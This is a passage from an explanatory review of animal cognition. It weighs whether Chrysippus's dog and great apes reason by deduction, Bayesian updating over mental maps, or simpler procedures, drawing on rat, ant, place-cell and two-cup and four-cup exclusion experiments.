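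### Hypotheses in a mental language

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues count Bayesian models as evidence *for* a language of thought because, in many models of human thinking, the hypotheses that receive probabilities are sentences or small programs in a mental language.

One example is *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (2012), by Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman, which models how children learn what number words mean. Young children can often recite "one, two, three" before they understand the words. They learn the meaning of "one", then "two", then "three", usually with months in between. Then, fairly suddenly, they understand how counting gives the meanings of the other number words they can recite.

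In the model, the child's hypotheses are rules for choosing a word when looking at a group of things. In plain English, three of them are:

- **One only.** If there is one thing, say "one". Otherwise, guess.
- **One and two.** If there is one thing, say "one". If there are two, say "two". Otherwise, guess.
- **Counting.** If there is one thing, say "one". Otherwise, set one thing aside, find the word for the rest, and say the next word in the list.

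The model builds such rules from a small set of operations, including recognising very small groups, removing an item from a group, moving to the next number word, and logical operations such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". Longer rules start with lower probabilities, and the counting rule's starting probability is reduced further because the rule has to apply itself repeatedly. The model then updates these probabilities using examples of number words applied to groups of different sizes.

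An example with made-up numbers shows how the counting rule can become more probable than its rivals. Suppose it starts out a million times less probable than the one-only rule, and a child who guesses chooses among ten words. When the child hears "four" used for four things, the counting rule predicts the word, while under the one-only rule it has one chance in ten. Each such example therefore reduces the gap tenfold. The two rules are equally probable after six examples, and after eight the counting rule is a hundred times more probable. In the full model, rules that cover only the first few words are the most probable for a time, so the simulated learner goes through the same stages as children.

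The logical structure in this model comes from the hypotheses. The counting rule contains an "if" whether or not it has a probability, and Bayes's rule applies equally to hypotheses in any format, including maps. So the model shows that probabilities and a language of thought can work together, but not that one requires the other. The model is some evidence that children have structured hypotheses. But Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman built the logical operations into it, so its success supports those operations only if models without them do worse.

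This argument doesn't apply to a small, fixed set of maps. The child must find one rule among infinitely many, and no brain could store them all in advance. A mental language can build any of them from a few parts, and the length of a rule provides a reasonable starting probability. The dog has only three hypotheses, all about equally simple, so it needs neither advantage.

However, the dog can't have a ready-made set of three maps for every crossroads, so it has to make new ones by drawing the paths it sees and placing the quarry's trail on each. This requires parts that it can rearrange, but not connectives, so the maps must be compositional but don't need logical structure. A dog would be closer to the child's position if it learned that its quarry takes the driest path after rain and the shortest path otherwise. That hypothesis is about crossroads in general, so no map of a single crossroads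 could express it.

Rescorla observes that models with sentence-like hypotheses are especially common in research on high-level thinking. Virtually all Bayesian models of perception, movement and navigation assign probabilities to sets instead. The dog's problem is navigational, but using sets to model it doesn't by itself favour maps, because sets can contain different kinds of things. Rescorla considers three: possible states of the world, physical quantities such as speeds, and mental representations. He leans towards mental representations, which could be maps or sentences.

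## Do animals have maps and weigh probabilities over them?

Rescorla's model assumes that the dog can represent the layout of a crossroads and assign different probabilities to the routes its quarry may have taken. Researchers have mostly studied these capacities separately, and in other species. Much of the evidence about maps comes from rodents and ants, and much of the evidence about probabilities comes from apes.

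### Tolman's rats

Edward Tolman argued that rats form maps because they seemed to know more about a maze than rewards had taught them. Lumen Learning's *Other Types of Learning* describes an experiment in which some rats found food in a maze from the start, others never did, and a third group found none until day 11. By day 12, the third group was as accurate as the rats fed from the start, so they must have learned the maze before they found any food. But they could have done this by learning which turn follows which, without learning the maze's layout.

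Taking a shortcut is better evidence of a map, because a memorised series of turns doesn't include the shortcut. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) taught rats a winding route to food, then blocked it and opened a set of new corridors. The rats tended to choose the corridor that led most directly to the food.

This result has not held up well. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, point out that there was a light above the goal, so the rats may have been heading for the light. In their own version of the experiment, people took no shortcuts. A researcher who posts as elduvelle (2026) has co-written a meta-analysis of attempts to repeat the rat experiment, and reports that the most solid attempts got completely different results. The review *Non Euclidean navigation*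 (2019) finds little evidence of truly novel shortcuts in any animal, and finds that people take them unreliably.

Chrysippus's dog chooses among three paths that it can see, so it doesn't need to take a shortcut. Rescorla's model could fit the dog even if the dog couldn't work out a direction across unfamiliar ground.

Tolman may have meant his "map" as a metaphor rather than a mental map. Delmore (2024), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that it stood for the factors that influence an animal's choice, and was sometimes an actual diagram of them. This contradicts the usual reading, which Delmore attributes to Rescorla among other philosophers, that Tolman abandoned behaviourism in 1948 by explaining behaviour through mental representations. Tolman often hedged, using phrases such as "cognitive-like map". He ended the 1948 article by applying the idea to racism, war and the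 upbringing of children, none of which involves navigation, and he hardly mentioned maps again in the remaining twelve years of his career. Two psychologists of the time, Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl, also took the maps for metaphors.

Delmore makes a good case that Tolman had no worked-out theory of how a mental map represents anything. The claim that Tolman meant nothing internal is less convincing, since he wrote that something like a field map forms "in the rat's brain". Delmore replies that "field map" was already Tolman's school's term for a kind of diagram. The modern case for maps doesn't depend on what Tolman meant.

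### Place cells and a map in pieces

That case rests largely on recordings from single neurons, which Jeffery (2024) reviews in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*. In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported neurons in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular part of its enclosure. These *place cells* fire in the same spot whichever way the rat is facing, and even if an experimenter removes a landmark or changes the lighting, so they aren't just responding to a view. Researchers later found *head direction cells*, which fire when the animal faces a certain way, and *grid cells*, each of which fires at many evenly spaced spots in a hexagonal pattern. Grid cells seem to help the animal keep track of its position by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration.

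These cells work somewhat like the mapping robots that Rescorla drew on. Path integration gradually drifts, and contact with a wall corrects the drift in grid cells, much as a sensor reading corrects a robot's estimate of its position. Simone, Steffen and colleagues (2026) go further in *Semantic map learning and externalization in an embodied neural agent*, writing that, according to rodent studies, the mammalian navigation system solves the same problem as the robot, which is to build a map while tracking one's own position on it.

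Jeffery doubts that the result is a single accurate map. When a rat enters a new enclosure, some of its place cells fall silent, others start firing, and the spots where others fire shift relative to one another. When experimenters stretch a box, some of these spots move with one wall and some with another, which changes the distances between them. Head direction cells can fire as if the same layout pointed north in one context and south in another. Jeffery concludes that the map is a mosaic of fragments that differ in scale and accuracy and sometimes lie on top of one another.

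The dog would need only a map fragment that covered the junction. Overlapping maps of one place would also suit the model, which needs three maps of the same crossroads. But context seems to select which of a rodent's maps is active, whereas the dog must keep all three active and favour some over others. Another mismatch is that place cells track the animal's own location, while the dog's three maps differ only in where *another* animal went. Robins, Aronowitz and Stolk, in *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps*, mention cells that track objects and other agents, which are closer to what the dog needs.

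Schwartz and Fresco (2025) argue in *Mapping content* that mammals' cognitive maps are also unlike beliefs, because they are non-conceptual, meaning that an animal can have a map without having concepts of the things on it. If they are right, a dog could use a map without meeting Evans's generality constraint. Rescorla's defenders might welcome that, but they would then have to explain how a non-conceptual map produces anything like the belief that the quarry took path C.

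### Ants with one-way routes

Desert ants find their way home over long distances, but they don't seem to join what they know into one map. Wehner, Boyer and colleagues (2006), in *Ant Navigation*, used low barriers to make Australian desert ants walk to food by one route and home by another. They caught ants that had almost reached the nest and put them down on their own outbound route, at a spot each ant had passed several times. An ant with a map of the area could have walked home from there. Instead, the ants wandered around searching:

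- They came across their outbound routes 41 times. In four cases they followed the route briefly, and in the other 37 they walked straight across it.
- They came across their homeward routes 11 times, and in seven cases they followed the route all the way to the nest.
- Not one of the 40 ants that the researchers tracked for three minutes headed for the nest's actual position.

Wehner and colleagues conclude that landmarks prompt an ant to do certain things at certain stages of its trip, but that the ant doesn't learn its position from them.

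This conflicts with an argument by the psychologist Charles Gallistel, which is discussed in *Computation and cognitive maps*, an article in *Mind & Language*. According to the article, Gallistel holds that path integration in desert ants reveals a map of *metric* space, or space with definite distances. He takes this as evidence that ant navigation is systematic and works by computing with symbols, as Fodor and Pylyshyn thought. Metric space is symmetric, so the distance from the nest to the food is the same as the distance back. *Computation and cognitive maps* argues that ants break this symmetry, and proposes that they have *cognitive graphs* instead.

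A graph in this sense is a network of places joined by links, like a plan of bus routes that leaves out the distances. Some links can run in only one direction. *Non Euclidean navigation* proposes a slightly richer network, whose links carry rough local information about distance and angle. *How to build a cognitive map* (Whittington, McCaffary and colleagues, 2022) explains that an animal with coordinates can work out a direct route by subtracting its own position from its goal's, while an animal with only a network has to search from neighbour to neighbour.

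The dispute over whether insects have cognitive maps is still open. Dhein (2023) traces its history, and the Santa Fe Institute describes it as a stalemate because each side can explain the results with its own model.

The dog could use a graph instead of a map. The graph needs one junction, three links leading from it, and a mark on the link that the quarry took. Bayes's rule works on three such graphs, each with a different link marked, exactly as it does on three maps. A dog that navigated only by prompts for its own movements, as Wehner and colleagues think ants do, would be a problem for the model, because such prompts couldn't represent that the quarry went left.

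But if three labelled branches are enough, three symbols without parts might be enough too. The layout has a modest advantage because it connects each possibility to a direction in which to run, whereas a bare symbol would need a separate link to the right movement. Much of the evidence for place cells, grids and distances is therefore evidence for a richer capacity than the dog uses.

### Compromises between cues

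If brains hold probabilities about places, they should rely more on accurate information than on poor information. Suppose a wall and the animal's sense of its own movement give conflicting estimates of its position. The best compromise weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, a measure of how widely its errors spread.

Suppose an experimenter moves a wall by 20 centimetres. If the wall and the animal's sense of movement are equally accurate, the animal's estimate of its position should shift by 10 centimetres. If errors in the sense of movement are typically twice as large as errors from the wall, the wall should get four times the weight, and the estimate should shift by 16 centimetres.

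Jeffery reports that when experimenters moved the walls of an enclosure, the preferred spots of place cells and grid cells moved only about half as far as the walls. The cells were evidently combining the wall with another source, probably the rat's own movement, but a brain that averaged the two sources without regard to accuracy would also produce a shift of half. Jeffery also describes a more suggestive experiment, in which moving the end wall of a straight track shifted preferred spots near that wall more than those further away. This would make sense if walls were a better guide from close up, though a fixed rule that favours nearby walls would have the same effect. Neither experiment included the decisive test, which is to make one source less reliable and see whether its influence falls by the right amount.

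A computer model suggests how a brain might learn probabilities about its location without having Bayes's rule built in. *Predictive Learning Induces Probabilistic Cognitive Maps* (2024) describes an artificial agent that moved around with noisy vision and a noisy sense of its own movement. The researchers trained it only to predict what it would see next. Its internal states came to resemble the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian observer would assign to each position and heading, and they also resembled the activity of place cells. The resemblance was much weaker when the researchers trained it to reproduce its current view instead.

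Prediction probably helps because two places can look alike but lead to different views, so an agent that has to predict must keep track of where it might be. The dog's problem is similar in that the three paths may look equally promising until it sniffs them. But the agent's probabilities are about its own position. Also, a match between its internal states and ideal probabilities doesn't show that the agent uses those states *as* probabilities when it acts.

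### How apes bet on hidden food

Experiments on apes test more directly whether animals weigh chances. Haun, Nawroth and Call (2011), in *Great Apes' Risk-Taking Strategies in a Decision Making Task*, tested 22 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. The experimenters always put a small piece of banana under a yellow cup. They put a larger, 3-centimetre piece under one of up to four blue cups, either in full view or behind a screen. The ape then picked one cup and got whatever was under it.

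The apes chose a blue cup in 98.1 per cent of trials when they had seen where the large piece went, and in 83.7 per cent when the screen had hidden it. In the hidden trials they found the food about as often as guessing would predict, so they weren't detecting it in some other way. The table gives the median percentage of hidden trials in which apes chose a blue cup.

| Blue cups | Average banana from a blue cup | Small piece 0.5 cm | Small piece 1 cm | Small piece 2 cm |
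|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 cm | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| 2 | 1.5 cm | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 1 cm | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| 4 | 0.75 cm | 100 | 100 | 50 |

When the sure piece was 2 centimetres long, these apes gambled on four cups about half the time, although an ape that wanted as much banana as possible would never have done so. The size of the sure piece clearly affected their choices. The number of cups had a statistically significant effect when Haun and colleagues pooled all the trials, but not in the hidden trials alone, where it ought to have mattered most.

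They also report that how often the apes gambled in the hidden trials correlated at 0.85 with the gamble's expected value relative to the sure piece. This is limited evidence that the apes weighed probabilities, because apes that ignored the number of cups and gambled less as the sure piece got bigger would have produced a correlation of about 0.75. A later experiment, *Rationality and cognitive bias in captive gorillas' and orang-utans' economic decision-making* (2022), gives better evidence, because the apes' willingness to gamble rose steadily with the probability of winning.

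In the first row of the table, there was only one blue cup, so the large piece had to be under it, with or without the screen. But when the sure piece was 2 centimetres long, the median ape chose the blue cup in only 75 per cent of the hidden trials, although every ape had passed a test of choosing the larger piece. This matters for the dog because the apes may have been unsure of something they could have worked out, though perhaps a slightly larger piece just wasn't worth much to them.

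In *When maths trumps logic*, Hanus and Call (2014) looked at certainty more closely by offering chimpanzees two trays of cups, each with a different proportion of cups hiding food. The chimpanzees' choices depended on the ratio between the two probabilities, and they gave no special value to a tray on which *every* cup held food. The ratio between a certain reward and an even chance is two to one, the same as between an even chance and a one-in-four chance, so a chimpanzee that goes by ratios should find these choices equally easy. Eckert (2018) likewise found that chimpanzees' judgements of this kind follow Weber's law, by which two quantities are easier to tell apart the greater the ratio between them.

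A dog like these chimpanzees could still choose well at the crossroads, because it would only need to find path C much more probable than the other two. The chimpanzees' choices fit the map model better than the deductive one, but they don't rule out deduction, because the chimpanzees may have failed to notice that all the cups on a tray were full.

Apes can also choose by proportion rather than absolute number. Valone (2024), in *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian-like estimation in animals*, describes an experiment by Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues in which a person drew one hidden item from each of two jars. One jar held 12 pieces of a preferred food and 3 of a less preferred one, and the other held 100 preferred pieces and 400 less preferred ones. All four species of great ape tended to choose the item from the first jar, even on the first trial, before they could learn from the results.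 Giraffes and keas, which are New Zealand parrots, have passed similar tests.

The dog must connect probabilities with a layout, which is harder. Eckert (2021) tested this combination in chimpanzees. Two devices each released a random sample from a mixture of foods. A barrier divided each mixture into an upper and a lower part, so an ape had to consider both the proportions and where the food was. The chimpanzees succeeded when either kind of information was enough, but failed when the two conflicted. Eckert leaves open whether they couldn't combine the two kinds of information or the task was confusing for other reasons. Even so, the experiment they failed is the closest of these to what Rescorla's model requires.

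### Acting like a Bayesian

An animal can behave in line with Bayes's rule without calculating any probabilities. Valone uses the example of an animal foraging where half the patches are poor, 40 per cent are medium and 10 per cent are rich. If these hold 2, 8 and 20 items respectively, the animal can expect an average of 6.2 items when it arrives at a patch. If it finds a third item, the patch can't be poor, so (ignoring how quickly the items turned up) the probability of a medium patch rises to 0.8 and that of a rich one to 0.2. It can now expect another 7.4 items, so a Bayesian forager should be keener to stay after three finds than when it arrived.

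An animal that simply stays longer after each find would behave much like a Bayesian one. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the environment. If every patch holds the same number of items, each find means that less is left, so a Bayesian animal should become more willing to leave. According to Valone, three bird species and bumblebees searched differently after experiencing different distributions of food, as Bayesian models predict. Fruit flies choosing mates showed a similar effect. This counts against a fixed rule, but the animals might also have learned by trial and error which rule works best in each environment.

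Simple rules have explained some apparent successes. Capuchin monkeys passed tests with jars like those the apes saw, but they could have done so by avoiding the jar with more of the food they disliked. When experimenters put 200 disliked items in each jar to make this rule useless, the monkeys' preference for the better jar was only marginally significant. *Long-tailed macaques (Macaca fascicularis) can use simple heuristics* reports that macaques failed once the experimenters controlled for such rules. Dozens of species respond to how variable a reward is, but that alone is weak evidence of probabilities in the mind, because the pea plants in Ned Block's example do the same.

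To compute with probabilities, an animal needs internal states that rise and fall with the evidence, combine earlier expectations with new information, and guide choices it has had no chance to practise. The apes' success on first trials is evidence of the third ability. Chrysippus's dog is not evidence of it, because the dog may have hunted at many crossroads and learned that running down the last path after two failed sniffs usually leads to the prey.

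### Maps of sounds, birds and social rank

Neuroscientists increasingly use "cognitive map" for knowledge that has nothing to do with places. Whittington and colleagues describe hippocampal cells that respond to one range of sound frequencies, much as place cells respond to one spot. Brain scans have shown the hexagonal pattern of grid cells when people think about birds that vary in neck and leg length, about smells, and about social hierarchies. A similar pattern appears in monkeys when the things in front of them differ in the size and probability of a reward.

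In the monkey result, probability is one of the dimensions of the map, like north or east, whereas Rescorla's model of the dog assigns a probability to each map as a whole. A brain that can arrange rewards by their probability doesn't necessarily have different degrees of confidence in three maps of a crossroads.

Robins and colleagues ask what keeps such representations map-like, and distinguish several ways of extending a map. A brain might represent something arranged like space, such as pitch, which runs from low to high. It might represent something more abstract that it has derived from spatial information. Or it might attach other information to an ordinary spatial map, as people do when they memorise a list by imagining each item at a point along a familiar street.

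In the bird example, "map" still refers to a format. Position represents the lengths of the neck and legs, so moving one bird changes how it compares with all the others at once. Camp uses this feature to distinguish maps from lists of sentences. In the street example, the map is a real one, and the list items are merely placed on it.

The word "map" is less informative when it covers any network of relations. Whittington and colleagues treat family trees, friendships and the atoms in a molecule as graphs, and a creature could find Bob's grandmother by following links, the same way it finds a route. But a set of sentences joined by links from premises to conclusions is also a graph. If that counts as a map, then a dog with a language of thought has a map too, and we learn nothing about the format of its representations by calling them maps.

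Robins and colleagues suggest what the difference might be. A diagram of what depends on what can contain exactly the same information as a list of probabilities, but a mind can search the diagram in ways that don't work on the list, and damage will affect the two differently. On this view, researchers can tell which format a creature uses from what it finds easy and what mistakes it makes, but they can't observe either in a dog that simply picks the right path.

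## What explains an ape's choice of the other cup?

The closest laboratory equivalent to the dog's crossroads is a task with two cups and one piece of food. The animal doesn't see which cup the food goes into, finds out that one cup is empty, and then chooses. *Do chimpanzees reason logically?* (Engelmann, Haux and colleagues, 2023), a study of such tasks, begins with Chrysippus's dog. Apes usually choose the other cup. They might do so by deduction or by updating probabilities, but at least four other procedures would lead them to the same cup.

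### The two-cup task

Call (2004), in *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes*, tested 12 chimpanzees, 8 gorillas, 6 orangutans and 4 bonobos. As Melis describes it, a trial has four steps:

1. The experimenter shows the ape two empty cups.
2. The experimenter puts a screen in front of the cups and moves a piece of food behind it, so the ape can't see which cup the food goes into.
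3. The experimenter takes the screen away and shows the ape that one cup is empty.
4. The ape chooses a cup.

As a group, the apes chose the cup with the food more often than they would have by guessing. According to Engelmann and colleagues, chimpanzees that see the empty cup choose the other one on nearly every trial.

In another version, the apes could use only their hearing. The experimenter shook the empty cup and only lifted the other one, so neither made a sound. The apes again tended to choose the cup with the food. To do this by reasoning, an ape would have to work out that food in the shaken cup would have rattled. In control tests, the apes showed no general attraction to noisy cups or dislike of silent ones, and they hadn't learned to use the sound during the study. Call concluded that they understood that the food caused the noise.

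Many other species pass the two-cup task or a modified version of it. Schubiger, Fichtel and Mulcahy (2026), in *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring*, list capuchin monkeys, olive baboons, lion-tailed macaques, pigs, goats, dogs and African grey parrots. The review *Recent developments in parrot cognition* adds keas and two species of cockatoo. Children pass before age two.

Dogs can choose the correct cup when they see that the other is empty, but Call (2006), in *Inferences by exclusion in the great apes*, notes that Bräuer and colleagues found no evidence that dogs could solve the version with sounds. He also mentions a border collie that knew the names of more than 200 objects and could learn a new word by matching it to the one unfamiliar object among familiar ones. This is also a kind of exclusion, but it may involve a different mental process from finding food.

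### Avoiding the empty cup

The simplest procedure makes no use of the hidden food:

1. See that cup A is empty.
2. Don't choose cup A.
3. Choose whatever is left.

An animal that simply avoids the empty cup represents only that cup A is empty, and has no expectation about cup B. It would choose B just as readily if the experimenter had never hidden any food. Many mammals forage elsewhere when they find nothing in one place, so an ape might well behave like this.

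To test this explanation, Call used a method devised by the psychologists David and Ann Premack, in which the animal never sees an empty container. In the clearest version, the experimenter put a piece of banana and a grape on a platform in full view of the ape and covered each with a cup. Behind a screen, the experimenter took out one of them, for example the banana. When the experimenter removed the screen, the ape saw the banana between two closed cups. The experimenter threw the banana away, and the ape chose a cup.

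Apes tended to choose the cup that still held food. They didn't improve with practice, which suggests they weren't gradually learning a rule. Older apes did better, and those under eight years old rarely got more than 75 per cent right. This may be why three of the four chimpanzees in the Premacks' original experiment, all aged three or four, failed at first.

The apes might still have come to the experiment with a rule such as "if you see a banana, choose the grape's cup". In a control condition, Call therefore put an extra piece of banana between the cups before the screen went up. The experimenter again removed the banana from under its cup, and left one piece in the middle. When the ape chose, it saw exactly what it would have seen in the main condition. But this banana seemed to have been there all along, so it gave the ape no reason to think that a cup was empty. The simple rule would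 still have led the apes to the correct cup, yet they did no better than chance. The extra piece may have distracted them, but they also failed in two earlier experiments where a coloured chip, a peanut or a piece of apple signalled which food was left.

Engelmann and colleagues think that these results rule out "avoid the empty cup" as a serious alternative to deduction. The results show that apes can work out that a cup is empty without looking inside. But the apes had seen where both foods went, so they already knew that the grape was under its cup. They never had to infer "the food is under this one" from "the food is under one of these cups". An ape that avoids any cup it *believes* to be empty would also pass the test.

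The breadstick experiments by Schubiger and colleagues have a similar limitation. Orangutans and chimpanzees chose between an intact breadstick and a broken one, each with its middle covered and its ends sticking out. When the experimenter moved one end of the intact breadstick, the other end moved too. Only one of 12 apes used this cue at first. More succeeded after watching uncovered breadsticks move, and in the final experiment four of seven chose the intact breadstick in at least 81 per cent of trials. Neither cover was ever empty, so these apes weren't avoiding an empty container, but they may have been avoiding the broken breadstick without concluding anything about the intact one.

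A third cup provides a better test. In *The "avoid the empty cup" hypothesis does not explain great apes' responses* (2022), Call put two cups behind a barrier and left a third in view. He hid one piece of food under one of the two behind the barrier, then removed the barrier and showed the ape which of the two was empty. An ape that was only avoiding the empty cup would have had no preference between the other two cups, since it hadn't seen under either. The apes preferred the one that had been behind the barrier.

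The apes might have preferred any cup from the place where the food had disappeared. In the second experiment, Call therefore showed them what was under one of the two cups that had been behind the barrier, then removed that cup and any food. If it had been empty, the apes preferred the other cup from behind the barrier. If it had held the food, they had no preference, according to *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (Jones and Call, 2025). In both cases, no cup that they had seen to be empty was left on the table, so they must have been using what they had learned about the food. Schubiger and colleagues report that Call still thought a more sophisticated avoidance strategy was conceivable, but it would have to include expectations about where the food was.

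### One guess, treated as fact

An ape might have such an expectation without considering both cups. Leahy and Carey (2020), in *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts*, propose the following procedure:

1. Imagine the food under one of the cups, and take it to be there.
2. If that cup turns out to be empty, imagine the food under the other one.
3. Search where the food is now supposed to be.

On about half of the trials, the ape's first guess will be right and it won't need step 2. On the others, it will correct its guess and end up at the right cup too.

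This ape represents one location at a time and doesn't mark it as a guess. Leahy and Carey say it lacks *modal* concepts, such as "possible" and "necessary", and they think the same may be true of all animals without language and of children under about four. In their example, a young chimpanzee looking for its mother can go where it has most often found her and, if she isn't there, try another place. Melis points out that an ape can replace a wrong guess in this way without thinking that its earlier representation was inaccurate.

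The procedure accounts for some failures. If an experimenter drops food into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, an ape can be sure of catching it by putting a hand under each exit. Leahy and Carey report that great apes almost always covered only one exit, even after as many as 96 trials. An ape that treated its guess as a fact would have no reason to cover the other exit.

It also explains Call's three-cup results, if the ape imagines the food only under cups that were behind the barrier. This restriction does the same job as the dog's limited stock of maps. Leahy and Carey even accept that the first guess may be a Bayesian choice, with more probable places more likely to come to mind. The ape would then be like a dog that samples its maps but stops at the first one and believes it.

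Such an ape should be as willing to keep a choice based on a guess as one based on what it has seen. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, tested this with nine chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo. The experimenter put a whole grape under one of two cups, either in view or behind a screen. After the chimpanzee picked a cup, the experimenter replaced the other cup with a visible half grape. The chimpanzee could then keep its first choice or take the half grape.

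Chimpanzees took the half grape in 11 per cent of trials, on average, when they had seen where the whole grape went, and in 53 per cent when the screen had hidden it. All nine took the half grape more often in the hidden trials. This is close to what someone weighing the chances would do, because half a grape is worth the same as an even chance of a whole one. Individual rates in the hidden trials ranged from 8 to 92 per cent, which isn't surprising, because a choice between options with the same average value may depend on taste for risk.

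Leahy and Carey's possible answer is that animals can respond to signs of uncertainty, such as a faint mental image, without thinking that they might be wrong. An imagined grape may be fainter than a remembered one. The screen itself might also put off a chimpanzee that had often gone unrewarded after seeing one. Jones and Call therefore ran a second experiment with either one cup or two. The screen always hid the grape, so the chimpanzees had to imagine it in both cases. On average, they took the half grape in 11 per cent of trials with one cup and 37 per cent with two, although three of the ten showed no difference.

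This is good evidence against the single-guess procedure, but one explanation consistent with that procedure remains. A chimpanzee with long experience of such games might have learned that those with two cups and a screen often end in disappointment. It could then take the half grape without considering that the grape might be under the other cup.

### Two separate maybes

Another procedure includes both locations but no connection between them:

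1. When the food goes behind the screen, mark cup A as a place where it may be, and do the same for cup B.
2. If cup A turns out to be empty, erase its mark.
3. Choose a cup that still has a mark.

Engelmann and colleagues take this "maybe A, maybe B" account from Mody and Carey, and consider it a more serious rival to deduction than avoiding the empty cup. On this account, the ape doesn't represent that the food is under one cup *or* the other, so when it finds A empty, it learns nothing new about B and still thinks only that the food may be there. In a Bayesian model, the probability that the food is under B would rise from 0.5 to 1. The ordinary two-cup task can't distinguish the two accounts, because the ape should choose B in either case.

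Call's second three-cup experiment gives some evidence of a connection. When the removed cup had held the food, an ape with separate marks should still have preferred the other cup from behind the barrier, since nothing had erased that cup's mark. The apes no longer preferred it. But a small addition to the procedure would also explain this, since an animal might erase all its marks once it has found what it was looking for.

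Better evidence would be that finding one cup empty makes an ape *more* confident about the other. Jones and Call provide some in their last two experiments, where the chimpanzee chose a cup and then found out what was under the other one before deciding about the half grape. If the other cup was empty, the chosen cup had to hold the grape. If the other cup held the grape, the experimenter threw the grape away, and the chosen cup had to be empty.

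In the first experiment, the chimpanzees took the half grape more often when they should have, but the difference wasn't statistically significant over both sessions. One, Velu, chose correctly in all 24 trials. The experimenter had put the half grape where the removed cup had been, which may have drawn attention to that spot. About a year later, Jones and Call repeated the experiment with the half grape in a new position. They also had the experimenter pretend to take something from the empty cups, so that the movements would look alike. This time the difference was large, and statistically significant for six of the nine chimpanzees individually.

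Eight chimpanzees took part in both the original hidden trials and this last experiment. For each procedure, the table gives the average percentage of trials in which these eight took the half grape, calculated from their individual results, and what the procedure implies they would have believed about their own cup.

| What they learned about the other cup | Took the half grape | One guess, treated as fact | Two separate maybes | Probability that their own cup held the grape |
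|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | The grape is there | It may be there | 0.5 |
| It was empty | 12% | The grape is there | It may be there | 1 |
| It had held the grape | 73% | The grape isn't there | It may be there, unless finding the grape erases every mark | 0 |

Neither simpler procedure explains the fall from 48 to 12 per cent. A chimpanzee that was already sure of its guess couldn't become surer, and one that treated each cup as a separate maybe would have learned nothing about its own cup. The percentage fell for seven of the eight chimpanzees. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two experiments were more than a year apart, the half grape was in a different place, and two chimpanzees received apple instead of grapes in the last experiment. But even if two cups and a screen put the chimpanzees off, that doesn't explain the fall, because both experiments used them. Jones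 and Call also found no sign that the chimpanzees were learning a rule during the last experiment.

Deduction would explain all three rows of the table. The chimpanzee would draw no conclusion until it learned about the other cup, and would then infer whether the grape was under its own cup. Shifting probabilities would explain the rows equally well, and Jones and Call say that their experiments can't distinguish the two. The chimpanzees' mistakes are consistent with both explanations. They took the half grape in 12 per cent of the trials where their own cup had to hold a whole one, which might suggest some remaining doubt. But the same eight took it in about 5 per cent of trials even when they had watched the grape go under a cup, and a chimpanzee that deduces could also lose track of what it has seen.

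### "Absent" in place of "not"

José Luis Bermúdez's proposal, which he calls *proto-logic*, is closer to deduction than the other three. As Melis describes it, the animal represents *contraries*, and does so without concepts. Contraries are attributes that can't both apply to the same thing at the same time, such as "hot" and "cold". The pair that would help an ape with the cups is "present" and "absent":

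1. Connect the food's absence from cup A with its presence under cup B, and its absence from B with its presence under A.
2. After seeing inside cup A, represent the food as absent from A.
3. Go from the food's absence from A to its presence under B.
4. Choose cup B.

"Absent" functions like "not" here, but it is much more limited because it can only describe how a thing is related to a place. An ape that had it could represent that a cup is empty without being able to deny a complex thought such as "The food is under A or B".

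Contraries are also less reliable than negation. Water that isn't hot may be lukewarm, so we can't conclude that it is cold. There is nothing between "present" and "absent", so the cups are an unusually favourable case for Bermúdez. An animal that always relied on contraries should make mistakes with pairs like "hot" and "cold", but the experiments with cups don't test for this.

Proto-logic fits the results in the table as well as deduction does. With no information about the other cup, the ape can't conclude anything about its own and may prefer the half grape. If the ape learns that the other cup is empty, it can infer that the grape is present under its own. If it learns that the other cup held the grape, it needs a further connection, from the grape's presence in one place to its absence from the other.

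The difficulty is in the first step. The procedure has no word for "or", but something has to connect what is under one cup with what is under the other. Bermúdez suggests that animals have a primitive kind of "if", based on their understanding of cause and effect. That is plausible when an ape hears a rattle and concludes that there is food in the cup, but less plausible here, because the emptiness of one cup doesn't cause food to be under the other. Both result from where the experimenter put the food.

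If the connection is a thought made of two parts joined by something that means "if", then the ape's thinking has logical structure. The connection might instead be a habit of going from one representation to the other, which would need no logical structure. But the apes in Call's three-cup experiments connected only the two cups that had been behind the barrier. They must have based the connection on what they had just seen, which makes it more like a premise than a fixed habit.

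Chrysippus's dog would need still more, because it has three paths to choose from. If the quarry isn't on path A, it could be on B or C, so the dog must combine the quarry's absence from A with its absence from B to conclude that it is on C. Contraries could replace the "not" in this reasoning, but the dog would also need something that works like "and", or one "if" inside another.

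## What happened when experimenters added more cups?

With two cups and one piece of food, an animal that rules out the empty cup has only one choice left. Experimenters therefore added cups and a second reward, so that after ruling out the empty cup, an animal still has several to choose from, only some of which are certain to hold food. Psychologists developed these tasks for children and later gave them to a parrot, baboons and four species of great ape.

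### How the tasks work

In the three-cup task, one cup stands alone and the other two form a pair. Behind screens, the experimenter puts one reward under the single cup and another under one of the pair. The single cup must hold a reward, while each of the others has an even chance of holding one. The participant has no cup to exclude, so this task tests only whether they prefer a certain reward to a possible one.

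The four-cup task adds the exclusion:

1. The experimenter hides one reward under cup A or cup B.
2. The experimenter hides another under cup C or cup D.
3. The experimenter opens cup B, which is empty.
4. The participant chooses a cup.

The reward in the first pair must be under A, so A is the best choice. A participant who thought of each cup separately, as one that might hold a reward, would have no reason to prefer A to C or D.

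In a later version, the experimenter finds a reward under B and removes it. Cup A must then be empty, so the participant should choose C or D. This version tests whether participants are simply attracted to the pair that the experimenter has just handled. This attraction would help them when B is empty but mislead them when B held a reward.

The table shows how often participants following different procedures would make the best choice if they never lost track of anything.

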